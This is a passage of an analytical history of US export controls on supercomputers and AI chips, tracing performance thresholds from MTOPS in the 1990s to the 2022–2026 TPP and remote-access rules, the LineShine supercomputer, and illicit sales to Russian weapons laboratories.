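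When the Bureau of Export Administration announced the follow-up study, it said that machines of more than 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as Goodman and colleagues had predicted in the first study. This was an easy test, because the first study had forecast that the uncontrollable level would reach 7,500 MTOPS by then. American companies exported 3,967 computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more from January 1996 to September 1997, but only 329 were rated above 7,000. Whether a few hundred machines in 21 months are too many to track depends on how "uncontrollable" is defined.

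### What nobody had assessed

GAO published its review in September 1998 and made two main criticisms of the 1995 study. One was that the study lacked empirical evidence or analysis for its claim that computers below a certain speed were uncontrollable. For example, it suggested that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, but it did not estimate what tracking the machines would cost.

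The answer depends on where in that range the limit on trackable machines falls. Reinsch's prepared statement, printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), gave rough worldwide sales by speed: millions of machines up to 400 MTOPS, thousands between 1,000 and 5,000, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and hundreds above that. If 200 units are too many to follow, nearly every computer on the market was uncontrollable, but if the limit is several thousand, a threshold around 5,000 MTOPS might have held. Only the slowest group met the National Academies subpanel's production test for a commodity.

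Reinsch defended the study's evidence, telling the senators that its authors had collected confidential company data on sales and competition that they were not allowed to publish. If so, the conclusion may have been better supported than it looked, but outsiders could not check it, so a method meant to be open and repeatable had lost part of its advantage.

Reinsch and GAO also disagreed over where foreign buyers would get the machines. GAO found few foreign manufacturers. The subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and Russia, China and India built computers only in small numbers and of lower quality. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. Reinsch called that the right answer to the wrong question, because American-made computers were themselves on sale worldwide, including second-hand.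 GAO's own findings support him here. German and British officials told the auditors that their governments did not enforce American rules on re-exporting American machines that had been sold without a licence.

GAO also criticised the second premise. The Commerce and Defense Departments had asked the Stanford team to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but the team had described only American uses. The administration had not analysed the threat itself either. It had assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, including evidence of weapons programmes, the quality of their export controls, their relations with the United States and their licensing history. Those criteria help to identify a risky buyer, but they do not show whether that buyer could do anything useful with 5,000 MTOPS that it could not do with 1,000.

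Goodman answered that the data did not exist in usable form because the American government did not systematically collect information on other countries' military computing. The 1995 study had acknowledged the gap and recommended filling it, and the 1998 study repeated that the executive branch had provided little information. Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's findings to the Senate, accepted that the team could not have completed this part of the task without information that only the government could provide.

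The excuse is weaker for the government itself, because scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories had already gathered information on how countries of concern could use fast computers for nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department told GAO that this information had played no part in the decision, and Johnson testified that it was available "had it been sought". The Defense Department said it had taken the security risks into account in 1995. GAO replied that the department's evidence was about how American forces used computers, and that GAO had seen no study of other countries.

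GAO's case also has limits. The National Security Council refused to show the auditors the analyses used in the final discussions, so they could not rule out that officials had made a better argument in private. The auditors did not determine what the threshold should have been, and when Senator Carl Levin asked whether the 1996 change had harmed national security, Johnson replied that GAO did not have the capability to judge that. The review establishes that the government documented its decision poorly, but not whether a well-documented decision would have been different.

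Reinsch thought it would not have been. He acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then considered national security, the reverse of the order GAO wanted. He said a security analysis of machines below 2,000 MTOPS would certainly find harm, since people could design nuclear weapons on an office PC, but that the discussion was "arid" because nobody could stop the sales. This argument is reasonable for very common machines but much less convincing for computers of 5,000 to 10,000 MTOPS. Companies had sold only a few thousand of those, so the benefit to a weapons programme should influence how much a government is willing to spend on tracking them.

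In June 1998, two and a half years after the new rules began, the Energy Department completed a study of how faster computers could help nuclear weapons programs. According to GAO's summary, the benefit depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on having good test data. China stood to gain most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, and Russia less, because it had so much testing experience. A new nuclear state would probably build only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were adequate. India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons in May 1998, might now make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

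That range is entirely below the floor that Goodman and colleagues calculated for 1995. If both estimates were right, an earlier assessment of India and Pakistan would have confirmed a danger but not identified a threshold that could prevent it. GAO's account of the study gives no comparable range for China. GAO asked the Defense Department to find out how countries of concern used these computers and at what performance levels, and the department replied that it had already done so in 1995.

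## How ordinary computers overtook the threshold, 1997 to 2006

The 1996 policy set thresholds of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia. American officials changed these figures five times between July 1999 and January 2002, ending with a single threshold of 190,000. According to GAO, the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in the eight years from 1993.

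The table draws on McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO's reviews, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), which also lists the agency's earlier changes.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware around that time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Up to about 400 for models selling in the millions in the late 1990s |
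| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military | – |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | 3,000–4,000 for the fastest mass-market processor that summer |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 6,100 for a processor due that autumn; about 24,000 for a machine with four of them |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 26,000 for an eight-processor machine |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 6,500 for one Intel Itanium processor; about 190,000 for a server with 32 |

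After 2000 the threshold rose much faster than processor ratings. Between August 2000 and January 2002 it grew almost sevenfold, while the rating of a leading processor went from 6,100 to 6,500 MTOPS. New desktops in 2004 still rated only 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Officials based the threshold on the largest machine that manufacturers expected to build from ordinary processors, and that machine grew from four processors to eight and then to 32. They set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS, for example, because the industry expected to sell 26,000 MTOPS machines widely by early 2001.

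In the autumn of 1999, Apple jokingly advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer that the US government controlled, in a television commercial that showed tanks around the machine. The claim was true only in that sales to countries such as India or China fell under the advance-notice rule for computers above 2,000 MTOPS. A shop in Paris could sell the G4 to any customer.

### Reasons for Congress

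The notice requirement came from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which Congress passed in November 1997. The act also required officials to check on computers above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to these countries. If the President wanted to raise the level, he had to send Congress a report covering three subjects:

1. how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one;
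2. all the potential military uses of computers at the new level;
3. the effect of those uses on national security.

A new notice level took effect 180 days after the report, a delay that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. The notice level therefore lagged behind the licence threshold. In late 2000 a company could send a 20,000 MTOPS computer to India without a licence but still had to give notice, because the notice level was 12,500 MTOPS.

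GAO had complained in 1998 that nobody had assessed the military risk of exporting faster computers. The new duty should have produced that assessment, but GAO found that the President's August 2000 report listed only 22 military applications. The follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, which the Defense Department had helped to fund, listed 172 that Americans had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the President was freeing from licences. Defense officials said that they had no resources for a fresh review and had picked three of the study's ten categories.

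The count of 172 overstates the danger, because it records which machines Americans used, not which machines the work needed. The study warned that a slower computer might solve a version of the same problem. The third subject was the more serious gap. The August report said that most countries could not make good military use of fast computers, but it relied on a study whose authors had said they lacked the information to judge this. It also acknowledged that Russia and China had the necessary expertise, but did not examine what they might do with it.

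The report on the 190,000 threshold predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies as makers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one in May. The others planned theirs for 2003 or later, or had no plans, partly because they saw little software or demand for such machines. The Commerce Department had relied on an industry coalition's letter, company websites and informal discussions. It conceded that the market might have grown more slowly than expected, but argued that effective controls had to account for all the computing power a buyer could obtain, including clusters.

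### Many small machines

A cluster needs ordinary computers, a network and software that divides up the work. To forecast the weather, for instance, the software splits the map into blocks and gives each computer one. Each computer calculates the next few minutes of weather in its block. Because wind crosses from one block to the next, it then exchanges results along the edges with the computers handling neighbouring blocks, and the cycle repeats.

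The exchange makes a cluster slower than the combined speed of its computers. Suppose one computer needs 16 seconds for each cycle. Sixteen computers could do the calculation in one second, but if the exchange takes another half second, the cluster is only about 11 times as fast as one computer. With 64 computers it is about 21 times as fast, and it can never be more than 32 times as fast, because the exchange still takes half a second however many computers are added. Clusters speed up problems that need little exchange much more, but they barely speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

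Engineers had used this approach for years, and India's PARAM was an early example, but by the late 1990s the parts and software were on general sale. In May 1999 a technical committee that advised the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, when the civilian threshold for China and India was 7,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, confirmed the 70,000 figure in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". In December 2000, when the threshold was 28,000, GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines.

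Five computers, each with one 6,100 MTOPS processor of late 2000, together add up to 30,500 MTOPS, which is over the limit of 28,000. This sum overstates the cluster's performance. GAO cautioned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of processors, because the result ignores the time spent handing out tasks and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters of commercial parts performed up to about a third as well as the best large parallel computers that manufacturers sold complete. The last column below applies that one-third ratio as a rough discount.

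| Performance to match (MTOPS) | Computers needed by simple addition | Computers needed at one-third efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 5 | 14 |
| 70,000 | 12 | 35 |
| 85,000 | 14 | 42 |
| 190,000 | 32 | 94 |

Even after the discount, a buyer could match the August 2000 limit with 14 office computers. According to Livermore, linking them added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Universities around the world taught the programming.

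Running a cluster was harder than building one. Manufacturers of complete supercomputers supplied software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between memory, disks and archives, but the owner of a home-made cluster might have to manage much of this by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would be less of a burden for India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap. One Indian computing centre was already advertising its clusters even though it was on the Entity List.

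American officials never agreed on how much clusters had weakened the controls. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of complete computers from American manufacturers, and that their use abroad did not justify lifting controls on every class of computer. Officials in the Defense Intelligence Agency shared that view, but two other Defense Department offices thought that countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS. The State Department told GAO that clusters could do the vast majority of the work that controlled machines did, though sometimes a little more slowly.

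The Commerce Department quoted GAO's 2000 finding to defend the 2002 increase. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and more troublesome than finished machines, and that the higher threshold let cluster owners avoid those drawbacks by buying one. The two positions are compatible, because a control that a determined laboratory can get around may still slow its work, and removing the control gives up that benefit.

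### Looking for a better number

Apart from the problem of clusters, critics complained that MTOPS described even single machines badly. In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, academics and computer makers, who found that delivered performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. A computer rated at 28,000 might therefore perform like one rated at 14,000. That error was larger than the 40 per cent increase officials made in August 2000, when they raised the threshold from 20,000 to 28,000.

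The group still considered MTOPS adequate for a single processor, but by 2000 most experts in government and industry disagreed. The rating depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second. It left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory, even though many programs spend much of their time waiting for data.

GAO gathered twelve ideas for repairing the system but did not test whether they would work. The simplest was to count processors. For example, a computer with eight or more would need a licence for export to China, and officials would not have to revise the rule whenever chips got faster. The advisory committee objected that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, that very fast single processors would need exceptions, and that a processor count measured performance no more accurately than MTOPS. The rule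 would also have missed clusters, because a cluster's owner can use any number of small machines.

The committee considered replacing the theoretical rating with a result from Linpack, a standard benchmark program that times a computer as it solves a large set of equations. But the result changes with the operating system, so an exporter who does not know which one the buyer will install cannot give a reliable figure. Some manufacturers expected the industry never to agree on a benchmark and thought that designers could build machines to get around whichever one the government chose.

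Other proposals tied the threshold to the market. Sandia National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory, suggested that the Commerce Secretary identify every six months which American processors had gone into mass production. The threshold would be a multiple of one such processor's performance. Manufacturers would first have to prove that a product was an ordinary commercial one by selling perhaps 100 or 500 of them at home. Critics doubted the sales data and the government's ability to keep pace, and one official objected that such an index had nothing to do with national security. Officials were already setting thresholds from manufacturers' forecasts, so that objection applied equally to existing practice, and Sandia's method would at least have used completed sales.

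Another index was the TOP500, a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers that two universities update twice a year. A government could require licences for any machine fast enough to make the list or reach a chosen rank. Supporters liked that the test was open and that the threshold would not jump suddenly. But the machines' owners and makers supply the results, and the list's producers acknowledged that it might contain errors. By November 2005, 360 of the 500 entries were clusters, so machines that nobody had licensed would have helped set the threshold for licensing.

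Remote monitoring would control how exported computers were used instead of limiting their performance. A device attached to each computer would report to the United States, much as the National Academies subpanel had suggested in 1991. Laboratory officials and manufacturers told GAO that the buyer would have to cooperate, that a buyer left alone with the device could tamper with it, and that legitimate customers might buy elsewhere to protect their privacy. They also said that monitoring could not show what a computer was being used for. The United States could not supervise thousands of servers the way it had supervised one Cray in New Delhi.

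Only a few of the twelve ideas addressed clusters. One was to control the switches and cables that join computers together, but factories in many countries made them cheaply. Another was to raise the threshold to the performance a cluster could reach, which was then between 50,000 and 70,000 MTOPS. A third was to identify machines that clusters could not replace. The director of the Defense Department's computing programme described a control based on how fast data moves between processor and memory, which would separate specialised supercomputers from ordinary equipment. Industry experts estimated that manufacturers sold about 300 of the specialised machines a year.

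### Adjusted peak performance

MTOPS stayed in use after it lost credibility partly because it was written into law. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls but had to keep them because of the 1998 act. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that the act required MTOPS, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

In 2004 experts from government and industry chose a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP). GAO considered this to fulfill its 2000 recommendation for a panel of experts, though GAO had asked for a comprehensive review of the controls and the panel had only replaced the formula. The United States and Japan proposed APP to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who adopted it in December 2005. Three years earlier the State Department had told GAO that the other members would not accept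 a similar measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security added APP to American export rules on 24 April 2006.

The calculation is much shorter than the one for CTP:

APP = (R₁ × W₁) + (R₂ × W₂) + … + (Rₙ × Wₙ)

R is the highest rate at which a processor can add and multiply 64-bit floating-point numbers, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight: 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The new threshold was 0.75 WT.

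A processor that runs at 3 billion cycles a second and completes two operations per cycle performs 6 billion operations a second, or 0.006 trillion. An ordinary processor with this rate contributes 0.006 × 0.3 = 0.0018 WT, so a computer needs 417 of them to cross the threshold. A vector processor with the same rate contributes 0.0054 WT, so a computer needs 139.

APP's weights were its biggest departure from the old approach. They made the rule three times as strict for the specialised machines that clusters had most trouble replacing, but the threshold became very loose for ordinary processors. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern since 2002, all with extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would have needed no licence. Defense officials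 answered that many of these machines were already becoming obsolete, since a system lasts three to six years, and that small mass-produced servers would soon have passed 190,000 MTOPS anyway.

APP did not resolve the clustering objection. The formula can rate a large cluster that a company sells as one product, but an exporter can ship 417 separate computers, each rated at 0.0018 WT, without a licence, and the buyer can connect them into a 0.75 WT machine. The government had in effect stopped trying to prevent this. The Commerce Department justified raising the threshold so far by arguing that computing power was widely available, and it cited the 360 clusters on the TOP500 list as evidence.

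GAO could not find out why the level was 0.75. Officials had gathered a lot of data, including a study of 94 computers that the US government used for military and nuclear research, but they had not recorded how they got from the data to that number. They also had not listed all the potential military uses. The Defense Department now called that task impractical but had not asked Congress to drop the requirement.

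The new threshold soon needed raising too. Wassenaar members agreed on a higher APP level in December 2009, and an American rule followed after another presidential report to Congress in February 2011. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces that rule.

### Whether a moving threshold buys time

Some supporters of the controls accepted nearly all of this criticism. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, they argued that MTOPS gave everyone a common classification, that officials could raise the threshold as technology advanced, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. Even a limit that is repeatedly raised can make foreign laboratories wait for the newest machines while American laboratories use them.

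A Chinese company that wanted a 190,000 MTOPS computer in August 2000 needed a licence, but by March 2002, about 19 months later, it no longer needed one. It might not have had to wait that long, because most applicants got licences. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. In fiscal year 2005 it approved 13 computer licences, worth $4.4 million of the $46.5 billion in computer exports, and refused none to China, India or other countries in their tier.

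An approved licence can still be useful because it sets conditions on where the computer is kept and how its owner uses it. Enforcing those conditions depends on inspections, and the Chinese government decided when American inspectors could visit. In January 2002 the Commerce Department had about 700 checks outstanding in China, although some were for older computers that no longer needed a licence.

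How much the delay mattered depended on the work. For calculations that divide easily into separate parts, the threshold meant that a foreign laboratory had to assemble and run a cluster. It was a greater obstacle where the parts of a calculation must constantly exchange data, or where an answer must arrive within seconds, as on a battlefield. These cases are the strongest argument for the threshold, and they support a narrow control on specialised computers. If manufacturers sold only about 300 of them a year, officials could plausibly have kept track of each one, as they had with the Crays of the 1980s.

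In April 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapon designers. The general export threshold was by then 85,000 MTOPS. Five linked computers, each with a 6,100 MTOPS processor, would have reached the 10,000 level at one-third efficiency. Chinese weapons laboratories were still under end-user controls, so an American company could not freely ship to one if it knew who the customer was. The Bush administration relied on the same kind of rule for processors in January 2003, when it dropped the performance limit on general-purpose chips for most countries but required licences for military users in China and Russia.

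By 2006 the Defense Department had scaled back its claims for export controls. It told GAO that they could not stop an adversary from doing military research and could only limit access to the most efficient and reliable computers. Such limits can delay an adversary modestly, and the value of the delay depends partly on what the government does in the meantime. In 2000 GAO had recommended that the department determine what countermeasures the United States needed against other countries' military gains from faster computers, including clusters. The department replied that it continuously assessed the capabilities of potential adversaries. GAO later closed the recommendation with the note "No action taken."

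## Performance thresholds for AI chips since 2022

In October 2022, after years of relying mainly on end-user controls, the United States returned to a strict performance threshold, this time for individual chips and aimed at China. These chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units, do many simple calculations at once, and AI companies link thousands of them to train their models.

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, the same argument made for supercomputer controls in the 1990s. It adds that China was also using AI for military decisions, electronic warfare and surveillance. The preamble also gives a reason for not relying on end-user controls. Existing limits on Americans' help to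 foreign weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew what their work was for, and China's merging of civilian and military industry made that harder to know, whereas a performance threshold works without such knowledge.

An exporter needed a licence to send China any chip that both had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Officials would normally refuse the licence. The requirement also applied to chips made abroad with certain American software or technology.

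### How the chip measures work

The 2022 measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. In the Bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Adjusted peak performance, the 2006 measure, counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which suits physical simulations. AI training can use much shorter numbers, so the 2006 measure misses most of what an AI chip can do. Like earlier measures, the 2022 measure is theoretical, and exporters calculate it from the highest speed the manufacturer advertises.

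In October 2023 the Bureau renamed the product total processing performance (TPP) and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon with advanced transistors counts.) Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, does up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 826 square millimetres:

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

Performance density = 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

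If a manufacturer cut this design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could link the three to recover most of the original's power. The density would still be 6.04, because performance and area shrink together. Since 2023, a data-centre chip has been in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The three chips would therefore need licences. If the design were cut into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside this category.

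The law firm Baker McKenzie described the density test as a response to a workaround in which a buyer uses many small AI chips in place of one restricted chip. Linking weaker computers into clusters had defeated the earlier computer thresholds in the same way. The density test makes the workaround more laborious, because the buyer must link a larger number of weaker chips, but does not prevent it.

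### Supercomputers by volume

The 2022 rule also brought back a legal definition of a supercomputer, a word that American officials had dropped from their rules in 1996. A system now qualifies if it can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). The Bureau illustrates this volume with racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, 400 of which would fit. They would reach the 64-bit threshold at an average of a quarter of a petaflop each. The volume condition excludes computers scattered across a campus, whatever their combined speed.

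Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Roughly 3,000 of them together reach 100 petaflops, so a medium-sized AI data centre can legally count as a supercomputer.

An end-user control uses this definition. It requires an exporter to get a licence for certain chips and computer parts if the exporter knows that they will help to build, run or repair such a machine in China. Officials expected the control to add five licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new chip and computer entries.

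They also required licences for more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. These included the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen and the National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had listed in 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work.

### From the A800 to the H20

In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it met both the processing-speed and the interconnect-speed conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the links between chips without reducing their processing speed. It did this for Chinese customers, turning the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. The figures below are derived from Nvidia's published specifications.

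| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 19 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
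| H200 | About 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The H800's performance was more than three times the rule's threshold. Its slower links between chips matter when thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link condition. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that it would now restrict any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or the new density threshold. It also created a lower band for chips it considered still useful for training military AI. According to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily,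 this band starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP about 30 points below 2,400 and a density of 2.9, so it fell outside both parts of the band. It did arithmetic roughly one-seventh as fast as the H800, but Nvidia restored the fast links and let the chip read its memory faster than an H100 could, because the rule measured neither. A trained AI model spends much of its time fetching data from memory when it answers users, so the H20 was better at running models than its TPP suggested. Critics had complained twenty years earlier that MTOPS also ignored memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, then agreed that summer to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue.

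In the 1990s officials raised their threshold to keep up with the market, but this time they tightened it after Nvidia designed chips to stay below it. The tighter rule left Chinese buyers with slower chips, so the cycle of redesign and tightening does not by itself show that the thresholds failed.

The Biden administration also tried to limit the total quantity of chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups, similar to the four tiers of the 1996 policy. Eighteen allied countries could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced refusal. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. The government never enforced the rule.

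### Case-by-case licences and rented chips

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 matches the H100 in computing speed and has faster memory. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) described the H200 as roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which still could not be sold to China.

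The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, kept the licence requirement but told officials to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Earlier measures had missed the H20's memory bandwidth. Officials named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips covered by the new policy. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so they appear to have set the TPP limit just above that of an existing chip.

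To get this review, an exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait for their own orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its users, including remote ones, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. A separate proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chips made in Asia have to enter the United States for the tests, which lets the government collect the tariff.

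Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more Chinese buyers had licences for H200s but that deliveries were negligible, with scrutiny continuing in Washington and Beijing. In January, Chinese officials had told some technology companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If they are right, American reluctance was not the main obstacle by then.

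Chinese companies had found that they could rent controlled chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a rule requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have totalled roughly 32 million TPP, well over the limit.

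Linked data centres that share work count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting one job between sites. The rule also covers chips that are already installed if their owner later rents them out in this way. This is meant to control diversion-in-place, and it depends on foreign data centres checking who owns their customers. Existing providers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. The rule also formally cancels the Diffusion Rule. A Chinese company could still rent 700 such chips without anyone needing a licence under the new limit. That is enough for many specialised AI models but far fewer than the largest general ones use.

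### LineShine

In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine displaced El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, from first place in the TOP500 ranking. LineShine is in the Shenzhen centre that the United States had singled out in 2022. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the machine uses a custom Chinese processor, the LX2, which has 304 cores (separate calculating units). Its 13,789,440 cores therefore make up 45,360 processors.

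| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack, 64-bit arithmetic (exaflops) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPCG, which depends heavily on moving data (petaflops) | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision (exaflops) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| Power (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 |

An exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The ten fastest machines, led by LineShine, were unchanged in the TOP500 (2026) list published on 16 November.

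The older goal of American hardware controls was to keep China from having the best machines for simulation, and LineShine shows that this goal was not met. The machine leads in 64-bit arithmetic and on HPCG, both of which reflect the kind of work that weather and weapons codes do. The HPCG result matters because home-made clusters had been weakest on problems that need constant data exchange. Nobody has shown that LineShine runs weapons calculations. The list also cannot show how long the controls delayed China, because owners choose whether to submit their machines.

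It is also unclear how independent the processor is. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) reports that the builders have not disclosed who developed the LX2, though the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research attributes it to Huawei.

LineShine is much weaker evidence about AI. It has no accelerators, the specialised chips that do arithmetic on short numbers very quickly. It came fourth on the mixed-precision benchmark, which mostly uses short numbers, behind the American machines El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast on that benchmark as on Linpack, while El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast. The builders may have used only general-purpose processors because American rules kept accelerators from them, as ITPro also suggests.

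However, the benchmark tests equation solving rather than AI training, and one computer is a poor sample of a country's AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) notes that most new equipment now goes to AI data centres, which the ranking doesn't cover. Chinese companies also make accelerators that LineShine doesn't use. The fourth-place result is therefore consistent with a shortage of AI chips but cannot establish one.

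### Whether the limits still bind AI training

The behavior of Chinese companies gives defenders of the chip rules better evidence. Some rent computers in Malaysia or Thailand, which would make little sense if equally good chips were plentiful at home. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had an interest in blaming the ban, but he was also admitting a weakness to competitors and investors.

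The rules raised the cost of training in China but did not stop it. DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules, and Chinese companies used data centres abroad to rent chips they could not buy. The small number of H200 deliveries is weak evidence of the rules' effect, because the Chinese government may have turned away chips that its companies wanted so that they would buy domestic ones.

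AI training also differs from the weapons calculations that the old controls were meant to stop. Once ordinary machines could run a particular calculation, no threshold could restrict it again. Developers of the largest AI models use more and more chips even as chips improve, so a limit on quantity can still constrain them years later. It has no such lasting effect on models that a few hundred chips can train.

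## American computers in Russian weapons laboratories, and whether they mattered

Under the 1996 rules, an American company selling Russia a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS needed a licence only if the customer was a military or weapons user. Within a year, American machines were running in Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories.

### Two routes to one ministry

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, Minatom, ran the weapons laboratories. In 1996 Hewlett-Packard applied for a licence to sell Minatom a Convex SPP-2000 computer, and IBM made a similar application. Johnston reports that one senior American official considered the ministry's laboratories the worst places in Russia to send a supercomputer. The administration refused both companies.

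In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that he had American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray Research a year earlier, had sold the ministry several machines without a licence. Mikhailov said they were for Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main weapons design laboratories, and were ten times as fast as anything Russia had had before. The press reported their speed as about 4,500 MTOPS. Government auditors later calculated that the laboratory could reach 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000, by linking them.

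IBM's computers went to the other main design laboratory, Arzamas-16. The company's East European subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Harold Johnson of GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he understood this to be the largest fine yet for such a violation. Silicon Graphics settled its case in 2003 and paid a criminal fine of $1 million.

### Why the sellers did not stop the sales

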